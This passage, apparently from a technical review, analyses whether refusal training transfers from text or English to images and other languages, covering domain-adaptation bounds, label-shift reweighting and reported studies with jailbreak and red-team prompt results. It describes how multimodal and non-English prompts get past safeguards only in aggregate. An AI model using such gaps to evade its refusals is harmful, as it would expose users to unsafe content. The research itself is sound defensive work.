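In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same kind using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two base rates, this is the entropy of their average minus the average of their entropies. In the example it is H(0.275) − ½[H(0.5) + H(0.05)] = 0.849 − 0.643 ≈ 0.205 bits, where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability p. The square root of the divergence, d_JS, behaves as a distance, and the bound is

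ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(representations))²

It holds when the first distance is at least as large as the second. If the representations match perfectly, the example gives ½ × 0.205 ≈ 0.10, less than a quarter of the 0.45 that follows from counting refusals.

Two steps in the proof weaken the bound. The first bounds the distance between the correct and predicted labels in each channel by the square root of the error there, which gives √ε_S + √ε_T ≥ 0.453. If the model is perfect on text, this implies an error of at least 0.205 on images, but the true minimum is 0.45. The second step uses the inequality √a + √b ≤ √(2(a + b)) to turn the sum of square roots into a sum of errors. This inequality is exact only when a and b are equal, and when one of them is zero it weakens the bound by a further factor of two.

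Zhao and Gordon show that, when representations match exactly, the total variation bound is the largest of the three they derive and a classifier can attain it. If every request in one channel is harmful and every request in the other is harmless, a model that always refuses has error rates on the two channels that sum to 1, which equals the total variation bound. The Jensen–Shannon bound here is 0.5.

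### Target accuracy during adversarial training

If matching causes the errors, accuracy on the target should fall as the match improves. Zhao and colleagues tested this with three sets of digit images. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers. The proportions of the ten digits differ between the sets. They trained a small network adversarially on four source–target pairs. For every pair, accuracy on the target rose quickly for fewer than 10 iterations and then declined gradually, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving.

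A declining curve could have other causes, such as the general instability of adversarial training, so they also made the proportions more unequal. In one test, they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and left USPS complete. In another, they kept only zeros and ones in both collections and removed 70% of the zeros from MNIST. If zeros and ones were about equally common to begin with, zeros now made up about 23% of MNIST and 50% of USPS, and perfect matching would force errors summing to about 0.27. The decline was steeper in these tests, as the theory predicts.

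Zhao and Gordon ran a similar experiment on income data from the 1994 US census and reported enough detail to compare the errors with the bound. In their data, 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earned at least $50,000, a gap of 0.197. Without adversarial training, a network's errors for the two groups summed to 0.275, and its rates of positive predictions differed by 0.189. With the strongest adversarial training, the errors summed to 0.360 and the rates differed by 0.028. The lower bound on the summed errors rose from 0.008 to 0.169. The errors were well above this minimum throughout, so the bound alone cannot explain their increase. At the second-strongest setting, the difference in rates had already fallen to 0.032, while the errors had risen only to 0.295. Most of the increase in error therefore came from the last step, which reduced the difference in rates by only 0.004.

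### The same argument for translation

Languages are the channels for which matched representations have seemed most natural, since a sentence and its translation have the same meaning. Zhao, Hu and Risteski (2020), in *On Learning Language-Invariant Representations for Universal Machine Translation*, proved that matching can fail here as well. In their simplest setting, an encoder maps sentences from two languages into one space, and a decoder turns each representation into, say, English. Training uses a separate collection of translated sentences for each language. If the total variation distance between the encoded languages is at most τ, then

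error from language 1 + error from language 2 ≥ (distance between the English sides of the two collections) − τ

Suppose the French–English collection is half news and half sport, while the Nepali–English collection is all news, drawn from the same distribution as the French news. The distance between the English sides is then 0.5. If the encoded distributions match perfectly and the decoder translates French without error, half of its translations from Nepali will be about sport, although none of the Nepali sentences are. With many languages and a separate region of the space for each output language, the error in the worst translation direction is at least half the largest such distance, minus τ/2.

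The theorem assumes that every sentence has a single correct translation and that any other output is an error. It holds even with unlimited data and computing power, and even if each language has its own encoder. But the decoder must have no access to the original sentence except through the matched representation.

Zhao and colleagues describe two ways around their translation theorem: giving the decoder access to the input, or assuming that the languages share a generative structure. In their model of that structure, each pair of translated sentences comes from a single point drawn from a common distribution of meanings, and each language has an invertible function that turns the point into a vector for the sentence in that language. The English sentences then have the same distribution whichever language they are paired with, so the theorem's lower bound falls to zero.

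They also prove that, under this model, a system can translate between two languages without direct examples, provided that a chain of translated collections connects them, each collection has enough sentences, and the functions are sufficiently smooth. The bound on the translation error, measured as a squared distance between vectors, grows with the sum of the errors along the chain. For 12 languages, 11 collections can be enough to cover all 66 pairs. If each pairs English with a different language, no chain has more than two links.

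The only possible outputs for refusals are "refuse" and "comply", so the distance between the English sides becomes the difference between the shares of requests that are harmful in each language. This makes the theorem much less restrictive for refusals than for translation. If harmful English requests are mostly about weapons and harmful Polish ones mostly about fraud, the contents may hardly overlap, and the translation bound could be close to 1. But if 10% of the requests in each language are harmful, the bound for refusals is still 0.

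The shared generative model assumes not only that both languages can express the same meanings, but also that people express each meaning equally often in both. This would fail if the English data came from a collection of attacks and the Polish data from everyday conversations. Matching individual translations avoids the problem because a request and its translation are normally either both harmful or both harmless, so pairing gives the two languages the same base rate of harmful requests.

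The exception for decoders that look back at the input also matters for language models, because their later layers use more than any single matched vector. For example, the average of a request's vectors at one layer could have the same distribution for text and images even if the model correctly refused 50% of text requests and 5% of image requests.

### Matching harmful and harmless requests separately

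Class-conditional matching removes the conflict with base rates. If harmful requests have the same distribution of z in both channels, and harmless requests do too, then for any refusal rule h

Pr_T[h(z) = 0 | harmful] = Pr_S[h(z) = 0 | harmful]

Pr_T[h(z) = 1 | harmless] = Pr_S[h(z) = 1 | harmless]

because each side is the probability of the same set of representations under the same distribution. The first line is the missed-refusal rate and the second is the over-refusal rate. The base rates do not appear in either line. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, state the same result for demographic groups. They train two discriminators, one that sees only positive cases and one that sees only negative cases. That requires labels in both groups, which a developer with unlabelled images does not have.

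The overall error can still change, because it weights the two rates by how common each class is. If the model misses 2% of harmful requests and refuses 10% of harmless ones, its error is 6% on text, where 50% of requests are harmful, and 9.6% on images, where 5% are. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that under class-conditional matching, the errors in the two channels sum to at most twice the larger of the two rates on the source. In this example, the limit is 20% and the sum is 15.6%.

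Perfect class-conditional matching also rules out perfect marginal matching when the base rates differ. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, prove this for any number of classes, on the condition that no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others'. With two classes, the reason is visible in one line:

D_S(z) − D_T(z) = (p_S − p_T) × [D(z | harmful) − D(z | harmless)]

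The left side can be zero everywhere only if the base rates are equal or if harmful and harmless requests have identical representations, in which case the model cannot tell them apart. In the running example, if the two classes do not overlap, the distance between text and images is exactly 0.45. The best discriminator would then be right 72.5% of the time on a perfectly class-matched model. A developer who kept training the model until the discriminator could only guess would therefore destroy the match that makes refusals transfer.

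### Reweighting when the images have no labels

Tachet des Combes and colleagues call the condition behind the two-line proof generalized label shift, because it allows class proportions to differ between domains. To approach this condition without target labels, they weight each source class by its share in the target divided by its share in the source. In the example, harmful text gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and harmless text gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. A batch of 100 text requests, half of them harmful, then counts as 5 harmful and 95 harmless requests. The discriminator compares this weighted text with the images, so the base rates match and the lower bound is zero.

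Matching the weighted distributions is necessary for generalized label shift, but not sufficient. Suppose 5 of 100 images are harmful, and the encoder places them among harmless text and 5 harmless images among harmful text. The weighted distributions still match perfectly, but the model answers every harmful image. The paper proves that matching is sufficient if harmful and harmless requests occupy separate regions, and these regions are the same in both channels. For unlabelled images, this condition assumes much of what the developer was hoping to achieve.

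The method also needs the target's base rate, which the developer can estimate from the model's own refusals. If m is the missed-refusal rate on text, o is the over-refusal rate on text and q_T is the share of images that the model refuses, then under generalized label shift

q_T = p_T(1 − m) + (1 − p_T)o, and so p_T = (q_T − o)/(1 − m − o)

For example, if m = 10%, o = 4% and the model refuses 8.3% of images, then p_T = 0.043/0.86 = 5%. The formula works as long as the model refuses harmful and harmless text at different rates.

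The estimate depends on the assumption that the rates from text apply to images. If the base rate is still 5% but the model misses 60% of harmful images, it refuses 5.8% of all images, and the formula gives a base rate of 2.1%. Refusals alone therefore don't show whether a model is missing harmful images or receiving few of them.

The procedure can also keep returning a wrong estimate. The paper proves that once the source error is zero and the weighted distributions match, the procedure returns the weights it is already using, whether or not they are correct. If a developer wrongly assumed a base rate of 20% and trained until both conditions held, the model would refuse 20% of images and the formula would return 20%. Labelling a random sample of images gives an estimate that doesn't depend on the assumed rate. With 1,000 labelled images and a true base rate of 5%, that estimate would typically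 fall between 3.6% and 6.4%. But the sample would contain only about 50 harmful images, too few to measure a low missed-refusal rate precisely.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues created 100 tasks from MNIST and USPS with different proportions of digits. Their weighted version of adversarial training beat the ordinary version on all of them, by 6.55 percentage points on average, and the gains were larger when the proportions differed more, as the theory predicts. In another test, they kept only 30% of the source examples from half of the digits. Accuracy on the target was 75.7% without adaptation and 83.2% with ordinary adversarial training. Using the true weights in the matching step raised it to 94.4%, whereas using weights only in the classifier's training raised it to 84.5%. This is better evidence than the declining curves that unequal proportions were the problem, because only what the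 discriminator compared had changed. Ordinary matching had merged digits over-represented in the target with digits under-represented there. The equivalent for refusals is that surplus harmless images end up among harmful text.

Ordinary matching still did better than no adaptation in that test. The lower bound limits how good a matched model can be, but an unmatched model may be worse. Each reported accuracy is the best that the method reached at any point in training, and finding that point requires target labels.

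Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, used only source data to decide when to stop training and obtained less favourable results. They compared 13 adaptation methods on 560 pairs of source and target datasets, covering images, tables and text, including toxic-comment detection. When class proportions differed severely, nearly all the methods did worse than a classifier trained only on the source. The weighted adversarial methods did better than the unweighted ones but often still fell below that baseline. A simpler correction worked better. At each pass through the data, it balances the source classes, uses the model's current predictions to balance the target classes, and trains with any existing method. Afterwards, it adjusts the classifier's output to the estimated target proportions. This often added 2 to 10 percentage points when the proportions differed widely. On the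 text datasets, the best approach overall was to skip matching and apply only the final adjustment to a classifier trained on the source.

For refusals, that final adjustment means moving the refusal threshold, which needs more caution than it does for digits. In the bell-curve example, the threshold that minimises the overall error is 2 when half of the requests are harmful and about 2.74 when 5% are. Raising the threshold to 2.74 in the second case reduces the overall error on images from 2.3% to 0.8% but raises the missed-refusal rate from 2.3% to 10%. A developer who considers a missed refusal much worse than an over-refusal could use the estimated base rate to correct the matching and leave the threshold where it was.

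## Safety training in text or English alone, tested in other channels

Many developers train refusals on typed English without matching representations across channels. They rely on whatever similarity the model acquired earlier, when a projector learned to fit images to the language model or the model processed text in many languages. The theorems don't guarantee that refusals will carry over, because this approach doesn't limit the divergence or the best joint error, but they don't rule it out either. Refusals will carry over if the model happens to make the same decision on a request and on its counterpart in another channel. Experiments that measure how often this happens provide a baseline for experiments that match representations deliberately.

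### Unlearning harmful text in models that accept images

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues ran an early test in *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?* (2024). They trained vision-language models on text alone, and the rate of harmful answers fell below 8% across seven datasets, in some cases to about 2%. An earlier version of the paper, *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024), used six datasets and two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6.

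Unlearning is training that makes particular outputs less probable. Here, the training raised the model's loss on harmful replies, lowered its loss on refusals of the same requests, and kept its predictions for harmless questions close to those of the original model. Only the language model's weights changed, while the vision encoder and the projector stayed frozen, so each image entered the language model as the same vectors as before.

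The table shows the percentage of LLaVA-1.5's answers that a safety classifier judged unsafe. Jailbreak in Pieces and miniJailBreakV are collections of attacks that combine images with text.

| Training | Text requests | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailBreakV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 75.7 | 37.5 |
| Unlearning on text | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| Unlearning on FigStep images | 11.1 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
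| Refusal fine-tuning on FigStep images | 15.1 | 61.1 | 38.2 |
| Refusal fine-tuning on JailBreakV images | 9.8 | 7.9 | 6.8 |

Text-only training reduced harmful answers to images much more than harmful answers to text, partly because images drew more harmful answers before training. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that multimodal training data offer no benefit and take about six times as long to train on. The comparison is less clear than that because FigStep, one of their image sets, is small and consists entirely of pictures of written text. Ordinary fine-tuning on the more varied JailBreakV images nearly equalled text unlearning on one test and came within five points on the other. The fairest comparison would have been unlearning on those varied images, which they did not try. The results better support their other conclusion, that the range of harms in the data matters more than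 the channel.

The transfer may occur partly because the model replies in text whichever channel the request came through. Unlearning penalises the continuation of harmful text, so it can take effect after the model has started to answer. In one example, the trained model first identifies the objects in a picture as drug paraphernalia and then declines to help with them. By then the harmful content is in words, as it was in training. Transfer of this kind doesn't require the image and its text counterpart to have similar representations when they enter the model.

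Accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures went from 68.2% to 68.5%, so the model had not simply begun to refuse images. But such questions seldom resemble harmful requests, and the main experiments did not test whether the model refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### English training against toxic text

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, ran the corresponding experiment for languages. They used direct preference optimization to train six models on 24,576 English prompts, each paired with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They gave the trained models about 1,000 prompts in each of 17 languages, sampled 25 continuations per prompt and scored them with an automatic toxicity classifier.

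For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, averaged over the languages. The share fell proportionally less for larger models, from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 56.8% to 23.2% for Aya-23 8B. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller proportional drop to the training method, which adjusted under 2% of the larger models' parameters. A smaller model also remained more toxic when they adjusted only a small part of it than when they adjusted more of it.

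They attribute the transfer to individual neurons. Using English data, they identified 36 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons that respond to toxic prompts and make toxic words more probable. Several of these neurons each promote words with related meanings in many languages. Preference training reduced the neurons' activity in all 17 languages. Suppressing these 36 neurons without any training reduced average toxicity from 0.175 to 0.032 on the classifier's scale of 0 to 1.

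Producing civil continuations is an easier problem than refusal, because civility is right for every prompt and the model can succeed by becoming more polite overall. A model trained to refuse has to separate harmful from harmless requests in each language, and a general shift towards refusing produces over-refusal. Li and colleagues note that earlier work had found only limited transfer for refusals of malicious instructions. In their own tests, fluency declined somewhat and general ability barely changed, but their task has no equivalent of over-refusal.

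### Does matching predict transfer?

English training did not help all languages equally, which allowed Li and colleagues to test whether languages with representations closer to English gained more. Their measure was bilingual sentence retrieval:

1. Take 200 toxic prompts that exist in every language and run them all through the model.
2. For each Hindi prompt, say, find the English prompt with the most similar representation at a given layer.
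3. Count how often this is the correct translation.
4. Average this accuracy over all the layers.

Across languages, retrieval accuracy correlated with the percentage fall in toxicity, measured on the most toxic continuation of each prompt. The correlation was 0.73 for mGPT, 0.59 and 0.66 for two sizes of BLOOM, and 0.78 for Llama 2 7B. Differences in retrieval accuracy therefore account for between 35% and 61% of the variation in that fall in a simple linear fit.

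This is the most direct evidence so far that naturally occurring paired matching predicts transfer, but it covers only 17 languages, and a 95% confidence interval for mGPT's correlation runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.9. The languages also aren't independent. Romance and Germanic languages form a cluster with high retrieval accuracy and large gains, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech gained least. Any other difference between these groups would produce a similar correlation.

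Like cosine similarity, retrieval is a loose test of whether a refusal rule will transfer. A harmful Korean request can be closer to its English translation than to any other English request and still fall below the refusal threshold.

### Similar representations or more pretraining data

A few months later, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, repeated the training against toxicity with the same English dataset and newer models. Toxicity again fell in other languages, but similarity to English predicted the size of the fall for only some of the models. A better predictor was each language's share of the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

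The table gives their rank correlations with the change in toxicity. Negative values mean toxicity fell more in languages that were more similar to English or had more web text.

| Model | Similarity to English | Share of web text |
|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | −0.22 | −0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | −0.20 | −0.40 |
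| Gemma 2 9B, base | −0.67 | −0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.08 | −0.44 |

Web text is a slightly more consistent predictor than similarity, although similarity does a little better for the base version of Gemma. Neplenbroek and colleagues describe the correlations with web text as significant for all models except the two Aya ones. However, if each of the 16 non-English languages counts as one data point, a correlation of −0.4 would arise by chance about one time in eight.

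They also measured similarity by the average cosine similarity between sentences and their English translations, rather than by retrieval accuracy. The two measures can rank languages in opposite orders. For example, each sentence in one language might have a similarity of 0.60 to its translation and 0.50 to other English sentences, while in another language the figures might be 0.90 and 0.91. The second language has the higher average similarity, but retrieval succeeds only in the first. Their weaker result therefore doesn't refute the earlier one.

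The two explanations are compatible, because more text in a language probably makes its representations more like those of English. Li and colleagues note that the four languages with the smallest gains also had the fewest tokens in mGPT's pretraining data. If the amount of data affects transfer only through matching, it should not help predict transfer once the degree of matching is known. Suppose transfer has a correlation of 0.7 with matching and 0.6 with data. If matching and data have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the correlation between data and transfer falls to 0.09 after accounting for matching. If matching and data have a correlation of only 0.3, the correlation between data and transfer is still 0.57 after the same adjustment, and data must also help in some other way. Neither study reports the correlation between matching and data, and with so few languages the estimate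 would be imprecise.

Common Crawl may also be a poor proxy for the models' training data, since most of their developers don't publish their training mixtures and the Aya models learned from data chosen to cover 23 languages. Testing whether safety changes when the matching is changed and pretraining is held fixed would separate the explanations better than more correlations could. Paired training of images and captions is one such experiment.

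Neplenbroek and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 more often replied in the wrong language after English training, a side effect that toxicity scores do not measure. In one example, a non-toxic continuation in another language replaced a toxic one in German. The Aya models became less toxic without switching language more often, so language switching cannot explain the whole reduction in toxicity. The tests covered question answering and fluency, but again had no equivalent of over-refusal.

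### English-only training for refusals

Recent experiments on refusals have had mixed results. Krasnodębska and colleagues report that English-only preference training does not ensure safety in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Transfer worked better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers correlational evidence for a possible reason. Harmful prompts in languages with little training text had representations close to those of culturally adapted prompts in the same language, but only weakly connected to those of harmful English prompts.

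*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable results. Its method, DeepRefusal, randomly removes the refusal direction from a model's activations while training the model to refuse, so that refusal no longer depends on that one direction. The training data were 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with nothing added for other languages. The paper tested four models on 440 harmful prompts translated into Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam. For Llama 3 8B, the rate of harmful answers was 20% to 29% before the training, depending on the language, and below 1% in all five afterwards. For Mistral 7B, the rate fell from 57% to 5% in French and from 21% to 6% in Marathi.

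These figures compare DeepRefusal with the original models. Xie and colleagues also trained models on the same data without removing the refusal direction, but they did not test those models in other languages. The improvement could therefore come from removing that direction or just from more English refusal training. Some of the original models' rates are also hard to interpret. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 21% of the Chinese prompts but only 4% of the Tamil ones, perhaps because it could not write usable Tamil.

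Over-refusal is the larger gap. On 200 harmless prompts from two standard test sets, the DeepRefusal version of Llama 3 refused 29%, and the other three models refused between 8.5% and 30.5%. Xie and colleagues did not measure over-refusal in the five other languages, where it could be worse. Suppose English requests follow the earlier bell-curve example, with projections on the refusal direction centred on 0 for harmless requests and 4 for harmful ones, but in Tamil the centres are 1 and 3. If training lowers the refusal threshold from 2 to 1, the rates change as follows.

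| | Threshold 2 | Threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed refusals, Tamil | 16% | 2% |
| Over-refusal, English | 2% | 16% |
| Over-refusal, Tamil | 16% | 50% |

A test that used only harmful Tamil requests and harmless English ones would show a large safety gain and a moderate rise in wrongful refusals. Without harmless Tamil requests, it could not show that the model now refuses half of them and is no better than before at telling them from harmful ones.

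### Adding translations, and training only the shared parts

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, looked for the parts of a model that produce refusals in several languages. They selected neurons that contribute to refusals of harmful requests but not to ordinary replies. They then linked neurons in adjacent layers that tend to be active together or that affect one another, forming chains they call safety pathways. Some of the English pathways also appear in other languages. Disabling these shared pathways made harmful answers much more common in those languages, while disabling an equal number of random pathways had little effect.

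The main training run used 802 harmful English requests with refusals, along with translations of them. A forerunner, *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), also added translations. The main run changed only the parameters on the English pathways, 0.5% to 0.7% of the total. Languages with less training text improved most. On AdvBench-x, a set of translated harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers fell from 49% to 1% in Swahili and from 40% to 2% in Bengali. The English rate was already below 2%.

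An additional experiment left out the translations. English-only training still gave Gemma 2 9B most of the gain. Its average rate on a second test set, MultiJail, fell from 12.3% to 3.9%, compared with 2.3% when translations were included. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 23.4% after English-only training and 8.3% with translations added. The effect of English-only training on Qwen3-8B is unclear because the paper lists a starting rate of 15% alongside these figures, but 28% and 44% in other tables that cover different sets of languages.

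Miao and colleagues also removed one language at a time from the training data and tested Gemma on the missing language. Its rate on MultiJail still fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on average across five languages. The drop was larger for Nepali (13.7% to 2.9%) than for Bengali (13.0% to 7.3%).

How much the choice of pathways matters depends on the model. Training an equal number of randomly chosen pathways lowered Llama 3.1's rate on MultiJail from 31.9% to 9.0%, compared with 5.0% for the selected ones, so most of Llama's improvement came from the training data. For Qwen3, training random pathways left the rate at 26.9%.

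Changes in over-refusal also differ by model. On XSTest, a set of harmless English prompts that sound dangerous, refusals fell from 6.4% to 4.0% for Llama 3.1 and from 0.8% to 0.4% for Gemma, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen3. The multilingual check used exam questions. The models refused less than 1% of them, but few exam questions resemble a harmful request.

Their paper includes a simple account of when English training should help another language. Let L_S be the model's loss on English refusals, L_T its loss on refusals in the other language, and η the size of a training step. After a small step on English data alone,

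change in L_T ≈ −η (∇L_S · ∇L_T)

where ∇L_S and ∇L_T are the gradients of the two losses. If the gradients are (2, 1) for English and (1, −1) for Bengali, their product is 1 and the step also improves Bengali refusals. If the Bengali gradient is (1, −3), the product is −1 and the same step makes them worse. Adding Bengali data with weight α contributes a further −ηα‖∇L_T‖², which is never positive. With the gradient (1, −3) and α = 0.2, this term is −2η, enough to outweigh the harm from the English data. That fits the greater reliability of training with translations.

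The account requires gradients to agree, which is a different condition from representations being similar. It also doesn't address over-refusal. Both losses cover only harmful requests, so a step towards refusing everything would reduce both.

In *One Anchor for All*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a related method to train on English safety data alone, this time with images. They changed only about 0.03% of the parameters, in neurons that respond to both harmful text and harmful images and that English shares with at least one other language. Although the training step used only English, choosing these neurons required harmful and harmless examples in English and five other languages.

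Qwen3-VL-8B's average rate of unsafe answers in these six languages fell from 27.7% to 8.1% when the harm was mainly in the image and from 18.4% to 5.9% when it was mainly in the text. On image-based harm, the final rate was 3.2% in Spanish, 4.8% in Chinese, 7.5% in English and 13.1% in French. For Llama 3.2, however, the rate on harmful French text rose from 2.0% to 3.9%. The training data included images, so the experiment tests transfer between languages but not from text to images. Shi and colleagues checked for over-refusal on ordinary requests about pictures, which would miss refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

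### When text is the weaker channel

All these experiments treat text, or English, as the safe starting point. The theorems don't require this. They limit how far the target error can exceed the source error, and the target error may well be smaller.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared how eight commercial models responded to adversarial prompts with and without images. Twenty-six professional testers wrote 363 prompts that combined text with an image, and an equivalent text-only version of each. Human raters judged how harmful the answers were. The first phase covered four models and the second covered a successor to each. None of the eight models is current now.

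| Model | Harmful answers, text with image | Harmful answers, text only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 5% | 12% |
| Pixtral 12B | 61% | 63% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 47% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 20% |
| Pixtral Large | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen Omni | 35% | 33% |

In the first phase, text-only prompts were more effective on average than prompts with images (about 34% against 31%), although Qwen VL Plus showed the opposite pattern. The first-phase figures in the table come from the paper's appendix and agree with the changes between generations that the paper reports, but the body of the paper gives different figures for some models. In the second phase, the gap nearly closed for every model except Pixtral Large. For GPT, it closed mainly because harmful answers to prompts with images tripled.

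In 211 of the 363 multimodal prompts, the image was harmless and the typed text was harmful. Only 89 placed the harmful text inside the image, and 63 paired a harmful image with harmless text. The result therefore does not show that these models handled harmful images better than harmful text. The developers' training data are also unknown, so the comparison cannot show how well text-only training transfers.

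Similar rates in the two channels are also weak evidence of matching. GPT-4o's rates of 9% and 30% mean that at least 21% of the pairs had different outcomes. GPT-5's rates of 27% and 26% could mean that anywhere from 1% to 53% of pairs had different outcomes, depending on how many requests succeeded in both forms.

Refusals complicate the comparison between model generations. The newer GPT and Claude models gave fewer outright refusals than their predecessors, and Ford and colleagues attribute much of Claude's low rate of harmful answers to its frequent refusals. GPT-4o's low rate of harmful answers to prompts with images could reflect good detection of harmful requests or a general tendency to refuse when an image was present. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because all 726 prompts were adversarial, and doing so would require harmless prompts with and without images.

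## Training images to match the hidden states of their captions

Xu and colleagues trained a vision-language model to represent an image much as it represents a caption of that image, which none of the training in the previous section tried to do. They then counted how often the model refused harmful pictures. If the decision to refuse depends on the representation, an image represented similarly enough to a harmful text should trigger the refusal that the model learned for text.

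### A picture and its caption

Xu and colleagues used 20,531 images that they class as toxic, showing pornography, blood, insulting gestures, alcohol, cigarettes, guns or knives. Each image has a caption with the same meaning, so a model can receive the same content as text or as an image. They compared how often three vision-language models refused each version. For knives, LLaVA-1.6 refused 43.06% of the captions and 1.22% of the images.

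*Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap on largely the same images. When asked to describe the images, four models refused less than 7% of the time in every category, although three of them refused more than 95% of harmful typed instructions. Those instructions asked for help with harmful acts, so part of this gap comes from a difference in content. Comparing each image with a caption that has the same meaning avoids this problem.

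Newer models still describe most unsafe images. When D'Incà and colleagues asked five models from 2025 and 2026 to caption such images, refusal rates ranged from 0.2% for Molmo2 to 22.9% for Qwen3.5.

### The layers where refusal arises

A model normally converts only its last layer's output into word probabilities, but an experimenter can apply the same conversion to earlier layers. Xu and colleagues did this while the model processed toxic text, to find the layers where words of refusal such as "sorry" emerge. At those layers, they found low similarity between the hidden states (their term for representations) of images and those of their captions. On their account, the meaning of an image shifts relative to text before it reaches the layers that produce refusals, so those layers do not respond to the image as they would to its caption.

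To test whether the mismatch matters, they added the caption's hidden states to the image's at those layers, and the model refused more often. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed only the representation. It also shows that the later layers can still produce a refusal when an image is present.

A refusal after adding the caption's hidden states is weaker evidence that the image was close to triggering a refusal by itself, because the added states carry the caption's own refusal signal. Suppose the model refuses when the projection on the refusal direction exceeds 2, a toxic image is at 0.5, and its caption is at 4. Adding half of the caption's state moves the image to 2.5, and the model refuses. But adding the same half to a picture of a kitten at 0.5 would also move it to 2.5.

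### Captions as targets and retrieved text as a guide

Their training method, text-guided alignment, builds the match into the model so that it needs no caption when someone later sends an image. For each training image, it works roughly as follows:

1. Obtain a caption, whose hidden states will be the target.
2. Retrieve a related text from a large collection.
3. Run the image, the caption and the retrieved text through the model and record the hidden states of each.
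4. Adjust the model so that the image's states move towards the caption's, and so that this match is better than the one involving the retrieved text.

In outline, the alignment loss adds up two terms for each layer j:

Σⱼ [−aⱼ + log(1 + exp(bⱼ − aⱼ))]

Here aⱼ is the cosine similarity between the image's and the caption's hidden states, and bⱼ is the corresponding similarity for the retrieved text. The first term falls as aⱼ rises. The second is a pairwise loss that depends only on the difference between the two similarities and is large when bⱼ exceeds aⱼ. If aⱼ = 0.4 and bⱼ = 0.6, the terms are −0.4 and 0.80, for a total of 0.40. Raising aⱼ to 0.8 changes them to −0.8 and 0.60, for a total of −0.20. Training also includes the usual loss for predicting the correct reply, because without it the model could match captions well but answer questions badly.

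The retrieved text roughly describes the image. For a photograph of a man holding a beer, it might be a sentence about people drinking in a bar, which is related but wrong in its details. The pairwise term trains the model to use the image itself to get those details right. The method also uses retrieved text at inference, when there is no caption.

Neither term depends on whether the image is harmful, so this is paired matching rather than class-conditional matching. As with translations, pairing normally gives the two channels the same base rate, which avoids the conflict over base rates.

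### How much of the text refusal carries over

The table gives refusal rates (%) for the trained model and, for comparison, for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 in the tests by Zhao and colleagues.

| Scene | Trained to match captions | LLaVA-1.5, unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 20.7 | 3.2 |
| Blood | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| Insulting gestures | 22.7 | 1.6 |
| Alcohol | 17.9 | 0.3 |
| Cigarettes | 17.3 | 0.5 |
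| Guns | 30.8 | 0.7 |
| Knives | 29.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | 21.2 | 1.0 |

The method can only pass on refusals that the language model already makes, so a better measure of transfer than the 21.2% average is the refusal rate on images divided by the base model's refusal rate on captions. For LLaVA-1.6, this ratio is 2.8% (1.22/43.06) for knives and under 5% in all seven scenes. After training to match captions, it is about 53% to 77%, depending on the scene. This is the clearest result so far in favour of matching. Textual unlearning, which Xu and colleagues used as a baseline, changes what the language model does with harmful content rather than how closely images resemble text.

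The guarantee for paired matching requires knowing how many individual pairs had different decisions. The share recovered does not show this, and neither do the overall rates for GPT-5 in the previous section.

The same guarantee explains the ceiling, because if every image had exactly the hidden states of its caption, the model would refuse images only as often as captions. Since at least 53% was recovered in every scene, the base model must have refused no more than about 18% of the captions describing blood (9.5/0.53). Raising the rate for images of blood above that would require better refusal training on text or some signal from outside the match, since better matching could not do it.

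A caption may also be an inadequate target. In *SafeCap*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case of replacing an image with text. They had Qwen3.5-4B write a caption, then gave a separate text model only that caption and the user's question. The average score on five safety benchmarks was 39.4, compared with 57.0 when Qwen3.5-4B answered from the image. With the base version of the same model, however, the caption method scored higher (42.8 against 38.3). The text model's own tendency to refuse also affects the comparison, so lost detail is only one possible cause of the lower score. Ma and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on multimodal safety data to train models to write a caption that mentions what matters for safety before answering. This raised average safety scores by 3.7 to 19.0 points across four models.

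### Is a photograph of a knife harmful?

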